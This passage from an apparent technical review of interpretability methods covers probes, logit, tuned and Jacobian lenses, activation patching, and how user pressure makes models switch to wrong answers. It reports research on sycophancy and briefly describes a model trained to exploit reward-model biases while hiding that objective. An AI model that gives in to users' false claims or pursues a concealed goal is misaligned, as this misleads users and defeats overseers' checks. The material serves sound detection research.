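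The practical gain was smaller. Averaged over the three models, the usual answer was correct on 21.2% of questions. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points (12% relative) over the usual answer. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. K is higher when a score ranks every wording of the correct answer above every incorrect answer, whereas reranking needs only one correct answer at the top. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the pool, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, but ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing it.

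Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause the gap by concentrating probability on a single answer or by favouring fluent answers over accurate ones. Their experiment cannot test this because it includes no base models. The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores involved no training. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels, with the external scores as its inputs.

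### Probes that read the model's own preference

The probability of one wording can understate how strongly a model favours an answer, because the answer's probability is split among wordings such as "Volvo", "Volvo Buses" and "It was made by Volvo". In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) define an answer's basin as the set of all continuations that yield it, and the basin's mass as their total probability. They propose that probes trained to detect correctness mainly measure this mass. If so, a probe could predict correctness better than the probability of any single wording does, yet add no information beyond the model's output distribution.

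The experiments tested the idea on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 base models, using multiple-choice questions, where the probability of an option's letter stands for the probability mass of the whole answer. Scores were averaged over different orders of the options. Some probes were trained on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer and others on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one, with correct labels in both cases. On the same unseen questions, the first group of probes chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The second group fell below that baseline. This happened in all twelve comparisons.

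Yu and colleagues trained another set of probes using only wrong answers. They gave the probes pairs of wrong answers and trained them to favour the one to which the model assigned a higher probability. These probes still selected correct answers better than the baseline did on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on SafetyBench. This suggests that a probe can pick correct answers without having learned correctness. However, the more probable wrong answers may also be closer to the truth, and the probes could have learned that instead.

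The finding bears on the probes of Gekhman and colleagues, who paired the model's usual answer, when it was correct, with an incorrect answer sampled at high temperature. In nearly all such pairs, the model prefers the correct answer. A probe that had learned this preference could beat the probability of a particular wording by capturing the model's preference across wordings, which might explain part of the 40% gap. It would not explain the cases where the model never gave the correct answer. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer in any wording, the total probability of correct answers is very likely below 0.3%, so a probe that tracked this total should rank them below the wrong answers the model often gives.

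### How a shifted threshold hides a good ranking

Wording matters much less when the model only has to answer yes or no. In Villuri and colleagues' verification task, the output margin is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If the software restricts the model to these two words, it answers yes whenever the margin is above zero. An invented set of eight conclusions shows how this rule can fail even when the margins are informative.

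| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 5.2 | yes | yes |
| valid | 4.6 | yes | yes |
| valid | 4.1 | yes | yes |
| invalid | 3.8 | yes | no |
| valid | 3.3 | yes | no |
| invalid | 3.0 | yes | no |
| invalid | 2.6 | yes | no |
| invalid | 2.2 | yes | no |

All the margins are positive, so the model answers yes to all eight conclusions and is right about four. Three of the valid conclusions score higher than all four invalid ones, and the fourth, at 3.3, scores higher than three of them. The valid conclusion therefore has the higher score in 15 of the 16 valid-invalid pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4 rejects all four invalid conclusions but also the valid one at 3.3, so accuracy rises from 50% to 88%. The AUC doesn't change, because the margins stay in the same order.

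The threshold offset measures how many standard deviations the mean margin lies from the decision point. The eight margins have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the offset is roughly 3.8. Sampling a few more answers would not reveal the ranking, because even a margin of 2.2 gives "yes" a probability of 90%.

The real model, Qwen3-0.6B, was in much the same state. It said yes on all 1,200 balanced trials and to another 503 false conclusions generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options changed nothing. Negating the question, which flipped every correct answer, lowered accuracy to 38%. The output margin was positive every time, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Without any training, the margin alone still reached an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

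Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold, again testing it only on proof structures left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. A probe on the hidden states reached 89.8%, so the threshold closed about four-fifths of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which a user with real questions would rarely know.

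Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four examples, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, but the AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the model had not become much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins achieved. Reasoning may therefore add computation as well as move the threshold.

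To see whether offsets also explain why accuracy varies between prompts, the researchers tested five models from three families with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 configurations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margins ranked the conclusions. A threshold fitted for one phrasing worked fairly well for another only if the two had similar offsets. Estimating the offset from prompts without real content gave only 55.9% accuracy.

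The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. In some of them, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a margin AUC of 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. Moving the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed near 50%. The model seems to have classified the conclusions correctly but assigned them the wrong letters.

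### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe distinguishes three explanations. If the margin ranks examples well but falls on one side of the threshold, the answer is miscalibrated. If a probe ranks them well and the margin does not, the answer is concealed, and moving the threshold should not help, whether it is reset directly or shifted by worked examples. If both rank them poorly, the answer is absent, though when the probe is linear, the information may still be present in a form that only a more complex probe could find.

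Most real cases are mixtures. The table covers three Qwen3 models on the logic task and the smallest of them on the maze task, which involves a series of moves on a grid.

| Model and task | Model's own answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Accuracy with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, logic | all yes (50.0%) | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
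| 8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |
| 0.6B, maze, 2–3 moves | all yes | 0.587 | 0.704 | – |
| 0.6B, maze, 4–6 moves | all yes | 0.538 | 0.581 | – |

On logic, the answer in the smallest model was mostly miscalibrated, and a small part of it was concealed. In the larger models, almost none of it was concealed. The probe beat the margin by 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, with confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. Even so, a probe trained on other proof structures gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong.

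The 8B model scored lower because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no", and the researchers counted these as errors. When they restricted the model to those two words, its accuracy was 94.3%. Comparing a probe with the free-text responses alone would have suggested that the hidden states held knowledge missing from the outputs, when the model had only failed to answer in the requested form.

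The maze task, in which the wording gives no clue to the answer, fits the account less well. On long paths, neither the margin nor the probe recovered much. On short paths, the margin's AUC was 0.087 above chance, less than half the probe's 0.204. On the logic task, the same model's margin had more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over chance. The share of the probe's signal missing from the margin was therefore larger on the task better protected against surface cues, although the model was weak at that task. The maze results of a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were closer to the logic case. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and applying a threshold to the margin raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

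### What the written answer gives away

For free-form answers, probes can also be compared with a classifier that needs no access to the model. Villuri and colleagues did this when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Their classifier used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. With labels from two stronger language models, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on the 4B model's answers, and the probe had 0.818. Under more lenient marking, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the two sets of features brought no improvement. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text.

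*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A probe had to choose one of four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong samples, it chose correctly 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and the presence of a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most sets of four contained an answer that software could not parse, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. After resampling so that every answer was parseable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, against 20.7 expected by chance, but surface features still did about as well.

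These results weaken evidence from reranking long answers, including Orgad and colleagues' earlier gains on word problems. They matter less for Gekhman and colleagues' findings, because the answers in that study were short names and its text-only classifiers performed at chance.

### Whether the offset comes from post-training

The 0.6B model's bias towards yes was present before post-training, so training on human approval did not create it. Villuri and colleagues checked the base versions of two of their models. The 0.6B base model already answered yes to nearly everything, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and a margin AUC of 0.91. The 4B base model had an offset of −0.2 and was right 91.4% of the time.

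It is harder to tell whether post-training made the bias worse. The offset was larger in the post-trained 0.6B model, at 4.6 standard deviations, but the researchers prompted the two versions in different formats. The post-trained model's margin AUC dropped to 0.60 with the base model's prompt, so the format alone can greatly change the result.

A separate experiment with newer models also found the problem before post-training. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answer was true, false or unknown, and scored each option by the log-probability of its full text. The post-trained 9B model chose "unknown" on 999 of 1,000 problems, for an accuracy of one third, while a probe on its hidden states was right 83% of the time. The 4B base model also scored at chance, although a probe reached 75%.

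With three labels, the correction needs two offsets. In one problem whose correct label was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Yan and colleagues added 3.25 to every score for "true" and 1.55 to every score for "false". This changed the scores to −2.64, −4.63 and −3.49, which put "true" first. They chose the offsets on unlabelled problems so that the model would give the three answers equally often. As few as 25 problems were enough to set the offsets.

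Across all 1,000 problems, correcting the outputs with fixed offsets raised accuracy from 33% to 57% for the 4B model and 60% for the 9B model. The probes reached 77% and 83%, so the correction closed just over half of the gap for both models. The rest of the gap may reflect truly concealed knowledge or distortions that differ from problem to problem. On ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, the correction helped OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B but had no reliable effect on two Pythia models, so the right answer is not always recoverable when a model gives a wrong one.

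### Why the two main results differ

A threshold offset cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Their disagreement with Villuri and colleagues is therefore about ranking. On the logic task, the probe's AUC was higher than the margin's by about 9% in relative terms at 0.6 billion parameters and 1% at 8 billion. On recalled facts, the gap in K was 14% to 57% for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This difference is too large to dismiss just because AUC and K are not identical measures.

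A model checking a conclusion can work from premises in the prompt and choose between two words, whereas a model naming a singer's record label has to recall a rare fact and choose from an open set of names that differ in wording and frequency. Names that are common in training text can receive high probabilities for reasons unrelated to the question, and no single threshold corrects for that. The logic experiments are also synthetic and use models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show that output probabilities rank recalled facts equally well.

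P(True), the strongest external score on recalled facts, may have understated what the models' outputs contain. It ranks answers exactly as the margin between the letters "A" and "B" does, so it is the counterpart of the yes–no margin on the logic task. But arbitrary letters reversed the 4B model's ranking on that task, and the models of Gekhman and colleagues may also have connected the letters to their meanings unreliably. Asking the same factual questions with "yes" and "no" in several phrasings, for both base and post-trained models, would show how much of the 40% gap remains.

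## Following the answer layer by layer with lenses and patching

Output probabilities don't show how a model's preference between two answers developed across its layers. If the final logits are 14 for Canberra and 16 for Sydney, Sydney may have scored higher from the first layers or may have overtaken Canberra near the end. The second possibility, in which middle layers favour the correct answer and later layers replace it, is called late override. Researchers look for it with lenses, which read intermediate hidden states, and with patching, which alters them.

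### The logit lens

A researcher can apply a transformer's output layer to earlier hidden states as well as to the last one. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. The method, called the logit lens, gives token w at layer l the score

logitₗ(w) = norm(hₗ) · u(w)

where hₗ is the hidden state, u(w) is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, and norm is a rescaling that the model itself applies before this last step. At the final layer, the formula gives the model's actual logits. At an earlier layer, it gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

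The invented values below show what a late override would look like in a 32-layer model when a user asks for the capital of Australia and insists that it is Sydney. The last column is limited to Canberra and Sydney.

| Layer | Canberra | Sydney | Margin | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
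| 32 (output) | 14.0 | 16.0 | −2.0 | 12% |

The hidden state is a running sum, so apart from the rescaling, any change in the margin from one layer to a later one comes from the layers in between. From layer 24 to layer 32, they add 2 to Canberra's score and 6 to Sydney's. The late layers therefore outweigh the right answer, Canberra, without removing it.

Such a table is reliable only if every layer represents Canberra in the same way. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, and the output layer uses the first as Canberra's lead over Sydney. A middle layer might store a strong preference for Canberra as (−1, 4), and a later layer might add the second number to the first, giving (3, 4). The logit lens uses only the first number, so at the middle layer it shows Sydney ahead by 1, even though the later layer turns that state into a lead of 3 for Canberra.

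This problem, called representational drift, occurs in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warns that its results are hard to interpret even where it seems to work.

### The tuned lens

To correct for drift, Belrose and colleagues learn a translation for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Aₗ and adds a vector bₗ before applying the output layer:

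tunedₗ(w) = norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) · u(w)

In the two-number example, a matrix that adds the second number to the first would turn (−1, 4) into (3, 4) and recover the lead for Canberra. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, so that the lens's probabilities q come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

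KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

summed over all tokens w and averaged over a body of text. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues trained such lenses on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found them more predictive and reliable than the logit lens. Their causal experiments also indicated that the lenses rely on features similar to those the models use.

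A trained lens learns to match the model's final answer, right or wrong, so it can hide an override. At layer 20 in the table, the logit lens gives Canberra 95%, while the model's output gives it 12%. The divergence for Canberra and Sydney is 0.12 × log(0.12/0.95) + 0.88 × log(0.88/0.05), or about 2.3, a large penalty. If the hidden state at layer 20 also records that the user insisted on Sydney, the lens can reduce this penalty by learning that such insistence usually ends in agreement. It would then show Sydney at layer 20, before the model has switched to it. This risk is greatest when researchers train the lens on the kind of prompt they want to study.

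Correcting for drift also does not guarantee a more useful readout. Liu and colleagues used features of the lens outputs at every layer, such as the rank of the model's chosen token, to predict whether answers to TriviaQA questions were correct. With Llama 3 8B, the predictions were 78.2% accurate using the logit lens and 77.9% using the tuned lens. The results for two Llama 2 models were just as close.

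### Activation patching

Lenses show what a hidden state resembles when researchers pass it through some version of the output layer. They do not show whether the rest of the network uses it in the same way. Activation patching tests this by replacing a hidden state during a run. For the Canberra question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the plain question and save its hidden states. It gives Canberra a probability of, say, 95%.
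2. Run it on the version in which the user insists on Sydney. The probability falls to 12%.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace the hidden state at the final token position with the one saved from the first run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new probability of Canberra, and repeat for every layer of interest.

The usual measure is the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

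share restored = (P patched − P pressured) / (P plain − P pressured)

If the patch raises the probability of Canberra to 60%, the share is (0.60 − 0.12) / (0.95 − 0.12), or 58%. A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a negative share means that it lowered the probability.

How this share changes with depth helps test for late override. If inserting the plain-question state at layer 20 restores almost the whole gap, the layers after 20 keep Canberra in place when they receive a state free of pressure, so the pressure must have had its effect earlier. If the patch restores almost nothing, the later layers must have brought Sydney back, which they can do because the user's words are still in the prompt and attention can retrieve them. At the last layer, the share is always 100% because the copied state alone determines the next token, so a high share there is uninformative.

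Patching the whole hidden state also transfers everything else that differs between the two runs. Researchers can narrow the patch to the output of a single attention or MLP block, and they should compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. They also use a related procedure, causal tracing, to test whether base models and their post-trained versions retrieve facts in the same place.

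Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, made this comparison on ordinary factual errors, using averages instead of a state from a single run. Four post-trained models answered questions built from 2,256 facts that share 62 possible answers, including countries and sports. For each answer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all questions to which the model gave it. The average, called the answer's centroid, shows where states tend to lie when the model is about to give that answer. When a model answered wrongly, Rana shifted its state by the difference between two centroids:

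h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

Here c_right belongs to the correct answer and c_given to the wrong one. Rana applied the shift at seven depths, to between 121 and 233 wrong answers per model. The shift produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases when applied nine-tenths of the way through the network, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same length.

Shifts made before a certain layer corrected at most 1% of errors. At that layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through each model, the share of questions whose state lay nearest the centroid of the model's own answer jumped. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. In the smallest model, even very large early shifts corrected no more errors than random ones did. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the final position only at the layer where the share jumps and overwrite anything added earlier, but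 did not test this.

As Rana acknowledges, a large change close to the output could write the answer in directly, so the success of late shifts is weaker evidence than it appears. The timing of the jump is more relevant to late override. When two models disagreed about a question, at least one of them was wrong. At the layer of the jump, each model's state was already closer to the centroid of its own answer than to the centroid of the other model's answer in 66% to 88% of cases. Many plain factual errors therefore seem to form when the answer first appears, without a correct answer being replaced later.

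Rana also examined near misses, in which a model answered the open question wrongly but chose correctly when shown options. In these cases, the right answer's centroid was already among the nearest at the jump. Ranking answers by distance to their centroids separated near misses from real gaps in knowledge with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking them by the model's output probabilities gave 0.77 to 0.82, so the intermediate states added little information to the output.

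### Late layers that replace a right answer

The idea of late override comes from research on misleading prompts. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi and colleagues (2023) studied false demonstrations, which are worked examples in a prompt that give wrong answers. Deng, whose own experiments found a different order of events, cites the paper as evidence that final layers can overwrite preferences formed in intermediate ones. When this happens, a lens on a middle layer can be more accurate than the model's answer.

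Each attention block in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel, and only these heads can carry the wrong answers from the examples to the final position. Heads in later layers that do this may therefore cause the replacement. An experimenter can test a suspected head by removing its output and checking whether the correct answer is still present at the final layer.

This effect arises from in-context learning, not alignment training. The model picks up a pattern from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. If five film reviews in the prompt carry the wrong labels, a model that mislabels the sixth is continuing the pattern, as next-token prediction trains it to do. Later studies used the same idea to explain why post-trained models give in to users, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

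### Late layers that correct a wrong answer

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports the opposite order, in which middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and later layers correct it. The main test set has 278 pairs of short contexts. The contexts in each pair offer the same two candidate answers and differ only in an element that reverses which one is correct, such as a negation. Of these pairs, 200 flip a value, 48 use explicit negation and 30 concern permission.

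At each layer, Deng applies the logit lens to both contexts, takes the margin between the two candidates, and subtracts:

D(l) = marginₐ(l) − margin_b(l)

In an invented example, the contexts are "The guard let Ana in" and "The guard did not let Ana in", and the candidates are "inside" and "outside". If "inside" scores 2 points higher because it is a more common word, this adds 2 to both margins and cancels out in D. If the margins at the output are 5 and −1, D is 6 and both answers are right. If the margins in a middle layer are 1 and 3, D is −2, so the negation wrongly shifts the scores toward "inside". Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the network's depth the wrong-dip, which is 2 in this example.

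A negative D is weaker evidence than Deng suggests in describing it as the middle layers committing to the wrong answer. In the invented pair, the middle layer favours "inside" in both contexts, which is the right answer in the first context.

Deng therefore added a causal measure, transplanting a hidden state from a middle layer into a run on a neutral prompt and measuring which candidate the model then favours. In ordinary patching, the receiving prompt is another version of the same question. Llama's dip was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with transplanted states. For Qwen2.5-7B, the causal dip was about 0.30. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that Llama's middle layers were badly wrong, even though their transplanted states barely favoured the wrong answer.

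The dip shrank with a tuned lens trained on the task's own material and returned with one trained on unrelated text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the phenomenon and corrected it away, a risk built into its training objective. But a task-trained lens might also be better at removing drift, and the size of the dip alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The causal measure is the better guide, although the model may not use a transplanted state in a neutral prompt as it would in the original.

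Using the causal measure, Deng compared nine post-trained models with their base versions. A positive difference means that the dip is larger after post-training.

| Model | Post-trained minus base | Paired t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
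| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |

The increase in Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters upwards is far too consistent to be due to chance. The reversal in Llama is less certain. If post-training had no effect on any of the nine models and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach a t value of 2.31 in either direction about 18% of the time. Even without the reversal, the table shows that post-training does not always enlarge the dip. All the models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so none of these differences was visible in their accuracy.

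A small experiment supports the view that the kind of training matters. Deng fine-tuned base Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct answers alone. Its accuracy on new items rose from 96.5% to 100%, but its causal dip nearly tripled, from 0.129 to 0.360. The same training reduced the dip in Llama-3-8B from 0.049 to 0.021. Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers while making its middle layers less accurate, but the effect depends on the model.

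To test whether late layers do the correcting, Deng multiplied the contribution of the last 15% of layers by 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Removing their contribution entirely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation task only from 98% to 95%. The errors were concentrated where the account predicts, with answers changing for 11% of items in the third with the largest dips and for none in the third with the smallest. On a second task, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. In Llama, they were 6.7% and 0%.

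The concentration of errors is good evidence that some answers depend on late correction, but the small loss of accuracy shows that most answers do not need the last 15% of layers. Deng's logit-lens readings support this. Even in the 32-billion-parameter models, the preference for a typical item last disagreed with the output at about 55% to 59% of the network's depth, so the correction was complete soon after the halfway point.

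### Why the two orders can coexist

Halawi and colleagues used false demonstrations, which supply a wrong answer that late layers can copy. Deng's contexts contain no misleading examples, and the models nearly always answer correctly. Because the settings differ, the results do not directly contradict each other, but together they show that layer depth alone does not identify the true answer. A researcher who treats the middle layers' answer as the model's real answer would be right when the demonstrations are false but wrong in many of Deng's cases.

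Examining only a model's errors can also make it look as if later layers override correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions. A lens on a middle layer is correct on 700, the final answer is correct on 800, and the two are unrelated. The lens will then be correct on about 140 of the 200 questions the model gets wrong, so 70% of the errors will look like overrides. But the lens will also be wrong on about 240 of the 800 questions the model gets right. Between the middle layer and the output, about 140 answers go from right to wrong and 240 from wrong to right, so accuracy rises. A claim of late override needs both counts, along with a patch showing that the later layers cause the change.

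### Reading words the model does not say

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have built a lens that uses causal effects from the start. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small nudge to a hidden state changes the final-layer states at the same position and at all later ones. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

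Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the hidden state by Jₗ and then applies the normal output layer. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the state unchanged. In the earlier two-number example, increasing the second number of the middle state raises the final lead for Canberra by the same amount, so the J-lens would count that number and recover the lead of 3. A tuned lens could also do this, but it learns to use whatever helps predict the final output. The J-lens measures which words a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts, so it can detect a word that the model is not about to produce.

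One comparison used a prompt whose answer, "red", required identifying Mars first. From the early middle layers upwards, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in later layers and gave meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens's top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, which hid the intermediate step.

Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the most concepts and the tuned lens the fewest. But the tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's next word at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The lens that best predicts the model's output may therefore be the least suitable for finding an answer that appears in earlier layers but not in the output.

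Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the models use the unspoken words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the hidden state, the answer became 6. On 50 such prompts, swapping in an alternative concept gave the corresponding answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the final answer, which suggests that they changed a step of the reasoning rather than inserting the answer directly.

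The researchers also built a linear difference-in-means probe for each unspoken concept and split its direction into a part that the J-lens can express as a few words and a remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-lens part in later layers. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little direct influence on what the model says.

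The lens can also reveal work that never reaches the output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while mentally evaluating 3² − 2. It copied the sentence, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the J-lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". They also examined a model trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for post-training and to hide this. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was a simple multiplication, while the logit lens showed neither at the same positions. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

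Post-training also changed when such words appear. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and feeling no more pain. While processing that sentence, before any request for advice, the post-trained model's top J-lens words included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain" and "feels". The two models gave similar replies in these comparisons, so the base model also had the relevant knowledge, but post-training led the model to use it earlier.

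But a word's presence in the J-lens does not prove that the model is using it. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. Information can also be present when no word for it appears. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, although no number appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered correctly, and numbers then appeared in the lens.

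The J-lens can miss a displaced answer such as Canberra, because it covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also lists words without the relations between them. If both "Canberra" and "Sydney" appear, the list does not show which one the model represents as the capital and which as the user's suggestion. To find out, a researcher would have to swap the two and see how the answer changes.

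## Testing whether later layers replace a correct answer under user pressure

User pressure is a more direct test than ordinary errors of whether later layers replace a correct answer. If a model says Australia's capital is Canberra when asked plainly but Sydney when a user insists on Sydney, the user's remark caused the switch, and researchers can compare the two runs layer by layer to see how. Halawi and colleagues found that late layers can copy wrong answers from misleading examples, and a user's wrong opinion might have the same effect.

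Researchers first ask each question plainly and keep only those the model answers correctly, because if the model could not answer a question, there was no correct answer to replace. They then ask each remaining question again, adding a wrong opinion from the user, and study the cases in which the model's answer changes.

### Three patterns of displacement

The invented numbers below are the margins of Canberra over Sydney that a logit lens might show in a 32-layer model. Under pressure, the final output favors Sydney by the same amount in both cases, but the margins in earlier layers differ.

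| Layer | Plain question | Under pressure: preference replaced | Under pressure: preference prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| 32 (output) | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

If later layers replace the answer, the pressured run follows the plain run at first, then shifts away from Canberra. If pressure prevents the preference for Canberra from forming, the runs separate as soon as the model begins to favour either city. Patching the plain run's layer 18 state into the pressured run can distinguish these cases. The patch would change little if later layers replace the answer, because the pressured state already favours Canberra almost as strongly, but it could restore Canberra as the answer if the preference never formed.

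The hidden states may also encode that the user's claim is false while the model agrees with it. This error signal can occur with either replacement or prevention. A lens that compares Canberra with Sydney can miss it, so researchers look for it by comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right.

If later layers replace the right answer, a readout could recover it from a middle layer. Prevention would leave no right answer there to recover, at least at the position where the model answers, even though the parameters still contain the fact. An error signal could show that Sydney is wrong without identifying Canberra as the right answer.

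### A correct preference that never becomes strong

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by one of the three wrong letters, chosen at random. The models chose the user's letter 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

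These rates overstate how often pressure displaced a correct answer. Wang and colleagues do not report limiting the questions to ones the models could answer correctly without pressure, and a model guessing at random would match the user's letter a quarter of the time.

To find the layer at which the answer turns, they applied the logit lens to the four letters and rescaled the resulting logits. The decision score of an option x is

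DS(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

where lₓ is the option's logit at that layer, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 4, then B has a score of 1, D has 0.75 and C has 0. The score shows which options lead but conceals by how much, since logits of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04 would give practically the same scores.

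In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in layers 1 to 10, with or without pressure. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer gained on plain questions, while the user's answer gained when the prompt included an opinion and became dominant at about layer 19. The corresponding shift in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came at layer 22.

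Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a structural override of learned knowledge, but their curves fit better with user pressure preventing the model from forming a strong preference for the correct answer. If later layers replaced a correct answer, its score would first rise and then fall. They report instead that, with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The curves average over many questions, including some on which the model resisted the user, so a few replacements could go unnoticed. But if replacement were typical, the correct answer's average score would have climbed nearly as high as it does without the opinion before dropping.

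Their patching experiment cannot show whether later layers replace a correct answer under user pressure, because they patched Llama's last layer, where a patch only transfers a finished answer. They chose the layer where the lens distributions of the two conditions differed most, which they identify as layer 32. Inserting the plain-question state there cut Llama's agreement with wrong opinions by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement on plain questions to 47%.

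### Where a panel's wrong answer enters

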